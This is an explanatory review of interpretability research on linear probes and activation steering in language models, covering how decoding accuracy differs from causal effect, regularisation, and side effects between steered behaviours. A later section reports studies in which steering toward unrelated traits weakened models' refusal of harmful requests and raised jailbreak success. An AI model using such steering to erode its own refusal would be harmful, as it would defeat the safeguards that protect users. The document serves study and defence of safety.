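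| Component | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Affects the output | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Has no effect | 11 | 0.000009 |

Without the penalty, the probe's weight on the useless component is more than 50 times its weight on the useful one. This hardly affects the predictions, because a weight of 11 on a coordinate that varies by 0.001 changes them by only about 0.01, while the useful component changes them by about 0.4. The probe is therefore accurate even though its weight vector points almost entirely along the useless component. If a researcher swaps activations between two inputs along that vector, only about 0.03% of the difference in the useful coordinate carries over.

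### Two tests of the explanation

Emneby and colleagues tested this on both a toy transformer and Llama 2 7B by comparing least squares, ridge regression and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns directions from the results of interventions, regardless of how well those directions decode the target.

The toy model predicts symbols from a process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends only on the probability of each state given the symbols so far, so the researchers could calculate the correct output after any change to those probabilities.

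The Llama experiment used 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and computed the expected decade from the model's probabilities for the next digit. It then swapped the activation's component along one direction at layer 8 between two people, for instance one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s. If the direction carries the birth year, the expected decade should move to that of the person who supplied the new value. The intervention loss is the mean squared distance from the correct result, so lower is better.

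| Model | Method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama 2 7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama 2 7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama 2 7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

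On both models, least squares decoded the target best but steered worst. On Llama, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge and DAS roughly halved the loss but gave only partial control. Taking the square roots of the losses gives a typical error of 3.7 decades with least squares or no intervention, 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS.

The least-squares vector might still have contained a useful direction if many components that do nothing individually had an effect together. To test this, the researchers ran DAS on the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights in Llama and found no combination that changed the output. This is strong evidence, but the test was not exhaustive because these components held only about 35% of the probe's squared weight.

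Ridge regression also did not simply pick the directions with the most variance. In Llama, it gave little weight to the leading principal component, whose variance was about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction.

Emneby and colleagues, however, chose the ridge penalty by intervention loss. They fitted probes with a range of penalties to predict the target, then kept the probe that steered best. If they had chosen by decoding accuracy on the data used for fitting, they would always have selected no penalty.

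Testing the probes on new examples would have helped identify the bad steering direction in Llama but not in the toy model. On Llama, the least-squares error rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge error hardly changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. On the toy model, least squares still decoded new examples about ten times as accurately as ridge, even though its direction had almost no effect on the output.

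These experiments show that regularisation can make an ineffective direction effective at changing its target, but they did not measure what else the edits changed. They also cover only one language model, and the derivation applies to least squares, whereas most probes use logistic regression.

### Good detectors that steer badly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) had already shown the gap between detecting and steering on a larger scale. The benchmark compared methods on 500 concepts in Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 examples per concept for each method.

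The researchers measured detection as the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To measure steering, they had a language model give each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each method and concept using half of the instructions and reported results for the other half.

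| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference in means were equally good at detection, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high for steering. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both tasks at once. It detected concepts about as well as the probe and steered much better, so the two goals are compatible.

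The sparse autoencoder results show most directly that better detection does not always mean better steering. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Choosing the feature that best detected each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

A low score doesn't show whether the edit did too little or spoiled the rest of the reply. With every method, the replies followed the instructions less well as the steering got stronger. A researcher who makes up for a weak direction by steering more strongly may therefore cause side effects that a better direction would avoid.

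### Which features a probe reads and which change the output

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find which parts of a probe's direction affect behaviour. They gave Gemma-2-9B true and false statements and told it to answer deceptively. A probe at layer 20 distinguished the true statements from the false ones with a detection score of 0.98.

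The researchers ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features in two ways. They first ranked them by the overlap between each feature's direction and the probe's weight vector. They then used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False", and ranked the features by that estimate. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features that overlapped most with the probe were not the ones the output was most sensitive to.

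Next, they removed sets of 16 features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest in the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by their contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
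| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features that overlapped most with the probe had a large effect on its score but a small effect on the model's answers. Removing the probe's whole direction still changed 18.1% of answers, almost the same share as removing the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score. A feature's contribution depends on how strongly it is active as well as its overlap with the probe, so a feature that overlaps heavily contributes little if it is rarely active.

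Even the effective features did not control honesty itself. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. An edit along these features would therefore push the model toward answering "False" whether or not the statement was true.

The study covers one model and one layer. The gap was smaller on held-out statements, where removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%.

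Tiwari and colleagues also found that a probe's largest weights can depend heavily on regularisation. They trained logistic probes on the same task with different penalties, and all classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly. Yet the unpenalised probe and the most strongly penalised one shared only about 4 of their top 30 features.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how much such weights can overstate the effect of editing a feature. They fitted a line relating each feature's strength to the probability of the model's answer and used the slope to predict the effect of an edit. On four models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, the effect estimated from the model's gradients was typically only 3–5% of that prediction. Tests with small edits confirmed the gradient estimates.

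The gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change from removing a single feature in 91–97% of cases, and the probes in only 17–35%. The probes did worse than chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Many features were active only at earlier tokens, which the probes did not read, so the probes predicted that removing those features would have no effect.

Guo and colleagues also show that more data may not solve the problem. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are always equal on natural text, but the model uses only the second. A probe that reads the first predicts the output perfectly. It also predicts that editing the first will change the output, but the edit has no effect. More natural text cannot reveal this, because the two coordinates never differ there. Researchers therefore need to run the intervention, or at least estimate its effect from the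 model's gradients.

### Sufficient and necessary directions

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour in a given context if adding it produces the behaviour, and necessary on the inputs tested if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that adding a direction may bypass the computation that normally produces the behaviour, and that a behaviour that disappears on one set of inputs may survive on another where something else compensates.

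Most steering experiments test only sufficiency, meaning whether adding a vector is enough to change the model's behavior. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a successful steering vector a "control handle". If a vector reliably makes a model more polite, the researcher can control politeness, but this doesn't show that the model itself uses a politeness variable along that direction.

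A direction can also matter to the computation without being useful for steering. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that erasing a direction linked to errors on medical questions lowered performance by 3.6 points, so the direction mattered to the task, but adding a fixed vector did not correct the errors.

To test whether a model needs some information, researchers usually fit a probe for it, remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether performance drops. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that this test doesn't settle the question, because the information is usually still there after the direction is removed. Suppose an activation stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. Performance collapses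 if the model uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second, although the activation still contains y in both cases.

The same thing happens in the example with formality and length. The average activations of formal and casual replies are 2.33 units apart, and removing the probe's direction still leaves them 0.47 units apart.

Jiang trained small models on three tasks that require keeping track of a changing state, such as whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. He then removed a probe's direction from the activations and fitted a new probe to the edited activations. The new probe was as accurate as the original in every case he checked.

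He then used a more thorough method from earlier research:

1. Fit a probe and remove its direction.
2. Fit a new probe to what remains and remove that direction too.
3. Repeat until no linear probe does better than chance, or until reaching a set limit.
4. Remove all these directions while the model runs, and compare the damage with removing the same number of random directions.

On two of the three tasks, removing a single direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set of directions eliminated 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated less than 4%. The models therefore did depend on information that seemed unimportant when only one direction was removed.

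The method is limited as a test and more limited as a way to edit behaviour. It often removed close to 100 directions from activations with 128 dimensions, which would be a poor way to change one attribute without changing others. It also removes only what a linear probe can read. Fel and colleagues erased the linearly readable information about the background at one layer while training their bird classifier. A nonlinear probe at that layer could still detect the background almost perfectly, and linear probes could detect it again within two layers.

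Redundancy causes similar problems for sparse autoencoder features. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that removing a single feature rarely changed a behaviour known to be linked to it, because other features carried the same behaviour. The paper therefore relied on adding features instead.

Later layers can also restore what an edit removes. To prevent this, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction at all 80 layers of a model and compared the results with those of removing a random direction.

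Neither kind of test measures side effects. In the example with two attributes, adding the probe's vector makes replies more formal, so the vector passes the test for sufficiency. It also makes replies longer, which only a separate measurement of length would detect.

### What probes are still good for

A probe that only monitors a model doesn't change its activations, so it has no side effects on behaviour. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that probes are increasingly used to monitor toxicity, truthfulness and deception. A correlated clue can improve such a monitor as long as the correlation holds where people use the monitor. In the example, length helps detect formality unless the model starts writing long casual replies.

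A probe can also make steering more selective. A trained probe has a boundary between examples with and without the attribute, which a difference in means alone does not provide. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses this boundary to choose which tokens to edit. A probe might therefore be used to determine when to steer, while another method supplies the direction.

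More accurate probes are more likely to find directions that affect a model's behavior, but statistical significance is a poor guide to which directions do. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed probe directions linked to a model abandoning its answer. Removing a direction with a probe score of 0.632 or 0.710 had no effect, although the 0.632 result was statistically significant. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to establish a general threshold.

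How much regularisation helps steering depends on how researchers choose its strength. Choosing it by the effect on the model's behaviour, as Emneby and colleagues did, is more reliable than choosing it by the probe's accuracy on held-out data, but requires running interventions. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses held-out accuracy to tune the penalty of its logistic probes and reports nearly perfect control when steering with them. But it counts an edit as successful if the probe's own output reaches the desired level, which does not show that the model's behaviour changed. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that restricting the probe to directions that strongly affect later layers also improved steering, and reduced median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

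Regularisation does not always give a better direction than subtracting averages. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, a ridge direction separated test examples about as well as a difference in means, but it was much less stable. Ridge directions fitted to separate halves of the data, with 50 items in each half, had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, compared with 0.82 for the difference in means.

Even a stable, well-regularised probe can still change correlated attributes. As λ grows, the weights in the ridge formula become proportional to the covariances with the target. For an attribute with two values, this is the same direction as the difference in means. In the example with formality and length, the ridge direction changes B's coordinate, per unit of A's, by

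(0.6 + 0.6κ) / (0.65 + κ), where κ = λ/n

This is 0.92 with no penalty, falls to 0.73 when κ is 1, and approaches 0.6 as the penalty grows. It never reaches zero because the examples contain more long formal replies than short formal ones. If formality and length were uncorrelated in the data, as they are in counterfactual pairs that differ only in formality, both the probe and the difference in means would point along (2, 0).

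## Why changing one behaviour changes others, and how far this can be predicted

Counterfactual pairs would give the right direction in the example with formality and length, but even the right direction can have side effects. Two behaviours may depend on the same directions in an activation, so changing one changes the other. Later layers also combine the information they receive. If a later layer uses formality to set the number of caveats, an edit that changes only formality at layer 16 may also change that number by layer 20.

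### Shared subspaces and the final decision

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested how far the geometry of activations explains the spread of an edit from one behaviour to another. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the "behaviours" are responses to five types of request that a model might refuse: harmful, copyright-infringing, sexual, deceptive and against platform policy. There were 100 requests of each type. At each layer, the researchers took these steps:

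1. They gave the model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse, and subtracted one last-token activation from the other.
2. They gave it the request again with an instruction to follow its safety policies, and recorded the decision margin, log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY).
3. They pooled the differences from step 1 across all types, found their principal components and kept the two that correlated most with the decision margin. These two components span the decision subspace.
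4. They removed the decision subspace from the differences. For each type of request, the first two principal components of the remainder span its behaviour subspace.

All five types lead to the same choice between refusing and complying, so without step 4, their subspaces could look alike just because each contains the direction for that choice.

To compare two subspaces, the researchers used principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair. The overlap is the mean squared cosine:

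overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂) / 2

The overlap between two subspaces is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Two planes with principal angles of 0° and 60° have an overlap of (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625. For two random planes in 4,096 dimensions, the expected overlap is about 0.0005.

The researchers then projected each type's subspace out of the activations and measured how much the decision margin changed for every type. A change of 1 in the margin multiplies or divides the odds of refusal by about 2.7. The table shows averages over the last 12 layers.

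| Model | Overlap between types | Effect on the same type | Effect on other types | Effect of removing a random subspace | Correlation between overlap and effect on other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 | 0.21 |

Removing the subspace for one type affected other types 91–96% as much as the target type. Weaker edits were no more selective. In one test on Llama, cutting the strength to a tenth reduced the target effect from 2.20 to 0.17 and the largest side effect from 2.50 to 0.20.

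This experiment makes isolating one type look especially hard. The researchers removed the decision subspace before measuring overlap, but the subspaces they projected out in the interventions still included the decision-related part. Some of the effect on other types may therefore come from deleting a refusal signal that all five types share.

Overlap only weakly predicted the size of the side effects. Even on Llama-3-8B, where the correlation was 0.43, overlap accounted for about 18% of the variance. Among the larger models, the correlation was 0.35 on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 on Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a different trend. Sharma and colleagues conclude that overlap helps identify which pairs can interact but not how strongly.

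Noise in the subspace estimates may hide part of the relationship. When the researchers re-estimated subspaces on Mistral-7B from resampled prompts, estimates for the same type had an average overlap of only 0.33, compared with 0.31 for different types at the same layer.

Sharma and colleagues explain the strength of the side effects by decision coupling, the angle between a type's subspace and the decision subspace. They argue that removing a subspace closer to the decision subspace affects other types more. Their measurements at the eighth layer from the output give mixed support for this. The angles below are the smaller of the two principal angles, and the effects are averages over the other four types.

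| Subspace removed | Gemma-2-9B: angle to decision | Gemma-2-9B: effect on other types | Mistral-7B: angle to decision | Mistral-7B: effect on other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against policy | 49° | 7.8 | 65° | 15.2 |
| Copyright | 37° | 3.2 | 72° | 1.5 |
| Deceptive | 75° | 7.4 | 35° | 0.5 |
| Harmful | 57° | 0.3 | 73° | 0.2 |
| Sexual | 80° | 0.8 | 56° | 16.8 |

On Mistral, the subspace for deceptive requests is the closest to the decision subspace, yet removing it had little effect. On Gemma, it is one of the furthest away, and removing it had one of the largest effects. The paper also reports that, for some of the bigger models, subspaces at larger angles to the decision subspace had larger effects. Decision coupling may contribute to the size of side effects, but it does not predict them reliably.

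The effect of one request type on another also depended on which type's subspace the researchers removed. On Gemma-2-9B, removing the against-policy subspace lowered the refusal margin for harmful requests by 6.7, while removing the harmful subspace lowered the margin for against-policy requests by only 0.2. The overlap between the two subspaces is 0.22 in both directions, so it cannot explain the difference.

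### Why similarity misses asymmetric effects

Ong and colleagues measured a matrix of 67 behaviours and found many asymmetric effects. Among pairs in which steering each behaviour significantly changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases, depending on the model. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

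Chance does not explain most of these cases. A stricter test, which both effects in a pair had to pass, confirmed all 39 opposite-sign pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 testable pairs on Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 on Qwen2.5-7B.

Cosine similarity, which researchers often use to judge whether two steering vectors will interfere, is symmetric. A prediction based on it alone must therefore be the same for behaviour A's effect on behaviour B as for B's effect on A. Whenever steering towards A increases B but steering towards B decreases A, the prediction gets one of the two signs wrong.

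Such pairs can arise because the direction that steers a behaviour may differ from the direction that later layers read it from. Suppose the steering vectors for behaviours A and B are

v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8)

and the model expresses each behaviour according to how far the activation extends along

r_A = (1, −1) and r_B = (0.5, 1)

The dot products give the effects:

| Steering vector | Effect on A | Effect on B |
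|---|---|---|
| v_A | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| v_B | −0.2 | 1.1 |

Each steering vector increases the behaviour it targets. Steering toward behaviour A also increases behaviour B, but steering toward B reduces A. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.6 in both cases.

Asymmetry in sign only partly explains why cosine similarity predicts these effects poorly. The best possible symmetric measure would still get 87–91% of the signs right in these pairs, because it would get only one effect wrong in each opposite-sign pair. On behaviours left out when fitting the prediction, cosine similarity explained just 6% of the variance in effects on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen.

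Ong and colleagues also tried several variants of cosine similarity, and the best of them explained 23%. Whitened cosine, which adjusts for how much activations vary in each direction, did best on the Gemma models, while plain cosine did best on Qwen. Someone who had not measured the side effects would not know which variant to choose.

### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

A better forecast should take account of what later layers do to a steering vector. Ong and colleagues predict the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j as

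predicted effect = ⟨W v_i, r_j⟩

The angle brackets denote a dot product, and v_i is the steering vector. The other two parts come from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model, which the researchers generated without steering:

- **W** is a matrix that predicts the activation at a later layer from the activation at the layer where steering takes place. On Gemma-3-4B, it maps layer 16 to layer 20. The researchers fitted it by ridge regression.
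- **r_j** is the weight vector of a linear probe, also fitted by ridge regression. It predicts the judge's score for behaviour j from the activation at the later layer.

If h is the activation at the steering layer, the two models together predict a score of r_j·(Wh + c) + d, where c and d are constants. Adding αv_i to h changes this prediction by α⟨W v_i, r_j⟩. Swapping the two behaviours changes the inner product to ⟨W v_j, r_i⟩, which can have the opposite sign. The prediction also works for behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, because the affected behaviour needs only a probe.

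To test the forecasts, the researchers left out one steered behaviour at a time, ranked its predicted effects on 37 to 46 other behaviours and compared the ranking with the measured effects. They included only behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. The table shows the average rank correlations.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
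| Whitened cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe alone, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Forecaster | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecaster ranked effects better than cosine similarity did. Copying the effects of a similar behaviour worked even better, but it only works if someone has already measured those effects.

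Among the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecaster got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases on the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right in 50–58% of cases. Cosine similarity got the sign right for 66%, 75% and 67% of its own largest predictions, and its differences from the forecaster could be due to chance. The evidence that the forecaster improves on cosine similarity is therefore stronger for ranking effects than for predicting their signs.

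The forecasts are not calibrated, so a researcher cannot use them to estimate how many points a score will change. They also miss most of the large side effects. Only 18–23% of the largest tenth of measured effects were also among the largest tenth of predictions. The forecaster predicted the correct sign for at least 90% of the effects in both groups.

The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is affected than on which is steered. The affected behaviour alone explains 34–49% of the variance, compared with 5–15% for the steered behaviour. A better way to find large side effects is to list how much each behaviour changed, on average, when researchers steered other behaviours. Researchers could use this list to choose which behaviours to test, and the forecaster to suggest the direction of each change.

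The results also depend on some steering data. Training W and the probes required no such data, but the researchers chose the ridge penalty for W using the measured side effects of behaviours other than the held-out one. With a fixed penalty, the correlation fell to 0.27 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.33 on Gemma-3-12B, and stayed at 0.35 on Qwen. Forecasts for a model that nobody has steered may therefore be less accurate than the table suggests.

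Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. Replacing W v_i with the actual change in the later activation during steering hardly improved the forecasts on two of the models, but refitting the probe directions to measured side effects raised the correlations to 0.65–0.70. The activation changes therefore contain much of the information needed for a forecast, but probes trained on ordinary text often use the wrong directions to extract it.

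### Why steering toward a harmless trait can weaken refusal

Loss of refusal is the side effect most important to predict, and researchers disagree about its cause. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters toward traits with no explicit connection to refusal, then tested them on 100 harmful requests. Without jailbreaks, the share of unsafe answers typically changed by less than 15 percentage points. With jailbreaks, it rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50, depending on the trait and the model. The trait's meaning did not always predict whether the models became more or less safe. For example, steering toward coordinating with other AI systems made them safer.

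Li and colleagues attribute these changes to overlap with a refusal direction, which they computed as the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity with this direction correlated with its effect on jailbreak success at −0.92 to −0.95. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made jailbreaks more successful. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, the correlation was 0.15. These figures come from the type of jailbreak with the clearest effect. The p-value for Qwen 3B implies that its correlation is based on only about nine vectors.

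The researchers then removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction. If that part caused all the change in safety, the change should have disappeared, but on average it shrank by only 11–25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. Another possibility is that overlap with the refusal direction mostly accompanies the real cause of the change.

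Ong and colleagues found no sign that vectors with more overlap with the refusal direction increase refusal more. The correlations between overlap and the effect on refusal were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 on the three models. The data are consistent with no relationship but not with a positive correlation above about 0.2. The paper also describes a disagreement on this question between Li and colleagues and *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), by Korznikov and colleagues.

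Li's group and Ong's both used Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the conflict. More likely, their results differ because Ong's group scored how strictly models refused borderline requests without jailbreaks, while the strong correlations in Li's study come from jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé found that a steered model can look safe on plain requests but lose much of its safety under a jailbreak. On current evidence, low similarity to one refusal direction does not show that a steering vector is safe.

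*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, weakens the original explanation. They used training to find the direction to remove instead of assuming it was the standard refusal direction. They then subtracted the steering vector's component along that direction and rescaled the result to the original length. The training favoured directions whose removal kept the model refusing harmful requests. It also required the new vector to have nearly the same effect as the original on prompts about the target trait, without making the model refuse more harmless requests.

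The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received unsafe answers, averaged over three traits, plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original steering vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

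Removing the learned direction from the vectors reversed most or all of the safety loss and kept 88–113% of their average effect on the target traits. The rate of refusing harmless requests that look dangerous rose by at most 4.2 points compared with the original vectors. For these three traits, most of the safety loss could be separated from the intended effect, but the standard refusal direction poorly identified the part of the vectors that caused the loss.

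Deleting a component that weakens refusal should at best return a model to its unsteered level of safety, but both Qwen models became safer than they were without steering. The training objective rewards extra refusal of harmful requests, so the method may have strengthened the models' safeguards as well as removing damage.

The results of reversing the steering also conflict with a simple account based on overlap. If a vector weakens refusal because it points away from one refusal direction, steering the opposite way should strengthen refusal. But the original vectors on Llama reduced average safety in both steering directions, and the corrected vectors on Qwen2.5-7B improved it in both.

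### Whether orthogonal directions avoid interference

Steering vectors can interfere with each other even when they are orthogonal, although making them orthogonal is a common remedy. Li and colleagues made each vector orthogonal to the refusal direction by removing its refusal component, but 75–89% of the average change in jailbreak success remained. Ong and colleagues cite a 2026 study of personality traits by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, in which orthogonal steering vectors still interfered with each other.

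In the forecasting formula, the side effect depends on ⟨W v_i, r_j⟩, so adding v_i can change behaviour j even if v_i and v_j are orthogonal at the layer where the researcher adds them. Suppose v_i is (1, 0), v_j is (0, 1) and the model reads behaviour j from the second coordinate at a later layer. If the layers in between add half of the first coordinate to the second, v_i becomes (1, 0.5) and changes behaviour j by 0.5.

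A model may also have too many concepts for all their directions to be perpendicular. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that three independent concepts can have perpendicular directions in three dimensions but not in two. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so some overlap is unavoidable if there are more concepts than dimensions, but it need not be large. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so a model could store many concepts along nearly perpendicular directions.

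The hypothesis concerns why the same steering vector works on some prompts and fails on others. For each prompt, Gao, Zhang and colleagues take the difference between the original activation and one that expresses the target concept, and they call the direction of this difference the central axis. They treat the difference as a sum of contributions from many concepts, each with a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts must cancel because the contributions add up to a vector along the axis.

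A steering vector averaged over many prompts rarely lies exactly along any one prompt's axis, so it also adds a perpendicular component. This component can help or hinder the target concept, depending on its direction. The researchers argue that its size can be predicted for a given prompt but its effect cannot, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference. For example, if three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), a difference of (1, 1) could come from equal amounts of the first two or from the third alone.

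The researchers tested the idea with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B. As they shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector, they had to steer more strongly for the target concept to appear, but the text stayed coherent at higher strengths. The perpendicular part therefore strengthens steering but also makes the text less coherent. To measure this part, they needed a separate axis for every test prompt, which an ordinary steering vector doesn't provide.

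In another test, prompts with similar axes did not need similar steering strengths for the concept to appear (correlation −0.03). This is consistent with the hypothesis, but also with any other explanation in which the axis leaves out something important about the prompt. The experiments measured the target concept and the coherence of the text, so they provide only indirect evidence about changes in other behaviours.

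Side effects seem hard to predict for particular kinds of prompt. Ong and colleagues checked whether differences between their six prompt sets were repeatable on Gemma-3-4B. After they subtracted each pair's average effect, the remaining differences correlated at only 0.28 between two halves of the data. Their forecaster predicts average effects, and testing a forecast for one kind of prompt would require much more data.

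## Finding the direction of one attribute from controlled changes to the input

To steer a single attribute, a researcher first needs data that identify its direction, which means that no other direction fits the data equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls a set of directions that fit equally well an equivalence class, and choosing one of them requires more data or a further assumption. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in a collection of texts, no method can learn separate directions for them from those texts alone.

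### Why successful steering does not identify a direction

One source of data is the model's output during steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that outputs always leave many directions open. Let o(h) be the model's scores for every possible next token, given the activation h at some layer. For a small edit,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

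where the matrix J contains the rate at which each score changes with each coordinate of h. Now suppose some vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, so Jv₀ = 0. All such vectors together make up the null space of J. Adding v₀ to the steering vector changes nothing:

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

The same holds for any multiple of v₀. This implies the paper's proposition that, for small edits, any steering vector has infinitely many others that point in different directions but have the same effect on the output. Extra prompts help only if v₀ affects the output for some of them.

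The argument requires J to have a nonzero null space, and it may not have one. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every coordinate of the activation, and vocabularies are much larger than activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that most directions have almost no effect in practice. As evidence, they report that over 200 prompts, activations varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But steering along a direction in which activations vary little may still affect the output. The sample is also small. If it contains one activation per prompt, it cannot vary along more than 199 dimensions for any model. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they do not verify that these low-variance directions are the null space of J.

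To test the idea, the researchers computed steering vectors for five traits, using 50 pairs of prompts for each. They added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector and used automatic classifiers to score the trait in replies to 100 new prompts, with and without the addition. The first two columns of numbers below give Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by their standard deviation, for perpendicular vectors of length one. The last two columns come from a separate test, with perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector. They give the size of the change in next-token scores caused by the addition, as a percentage of the change caused by steering itself.

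| Trait | Llama: difference in trait score | Qwen: difference in trait score | Llama: shift in token scores | Qwen: shift in token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.06 | 0.15 | 54% | 94% |
| Politeness | 0.16 | 0.12 | 84% | 100% |
| Sentiment | 0.10 | 0.15 | 71% | 93% |
| Truthfulness | 0.09 | 0.09 | 59% | 105% |
| Agreeableness | 0.19 | 0.16 | 71% | 85% |

All the differences in trait score, measured as Cohen's d, are below 0.2, the usual threshold for a negligible effect, and most are about as large as chance would produce with 100 independent replies per condition. However, the added vectors may have been too short to matter. If a steering vector is 10 units long, adding a perpendicular unit vector turns it by less than 6 degrees. In a further test with different kinds of prompt, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this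 to noisy classifiers, although Cohen's d already divides by the spread of the scores.

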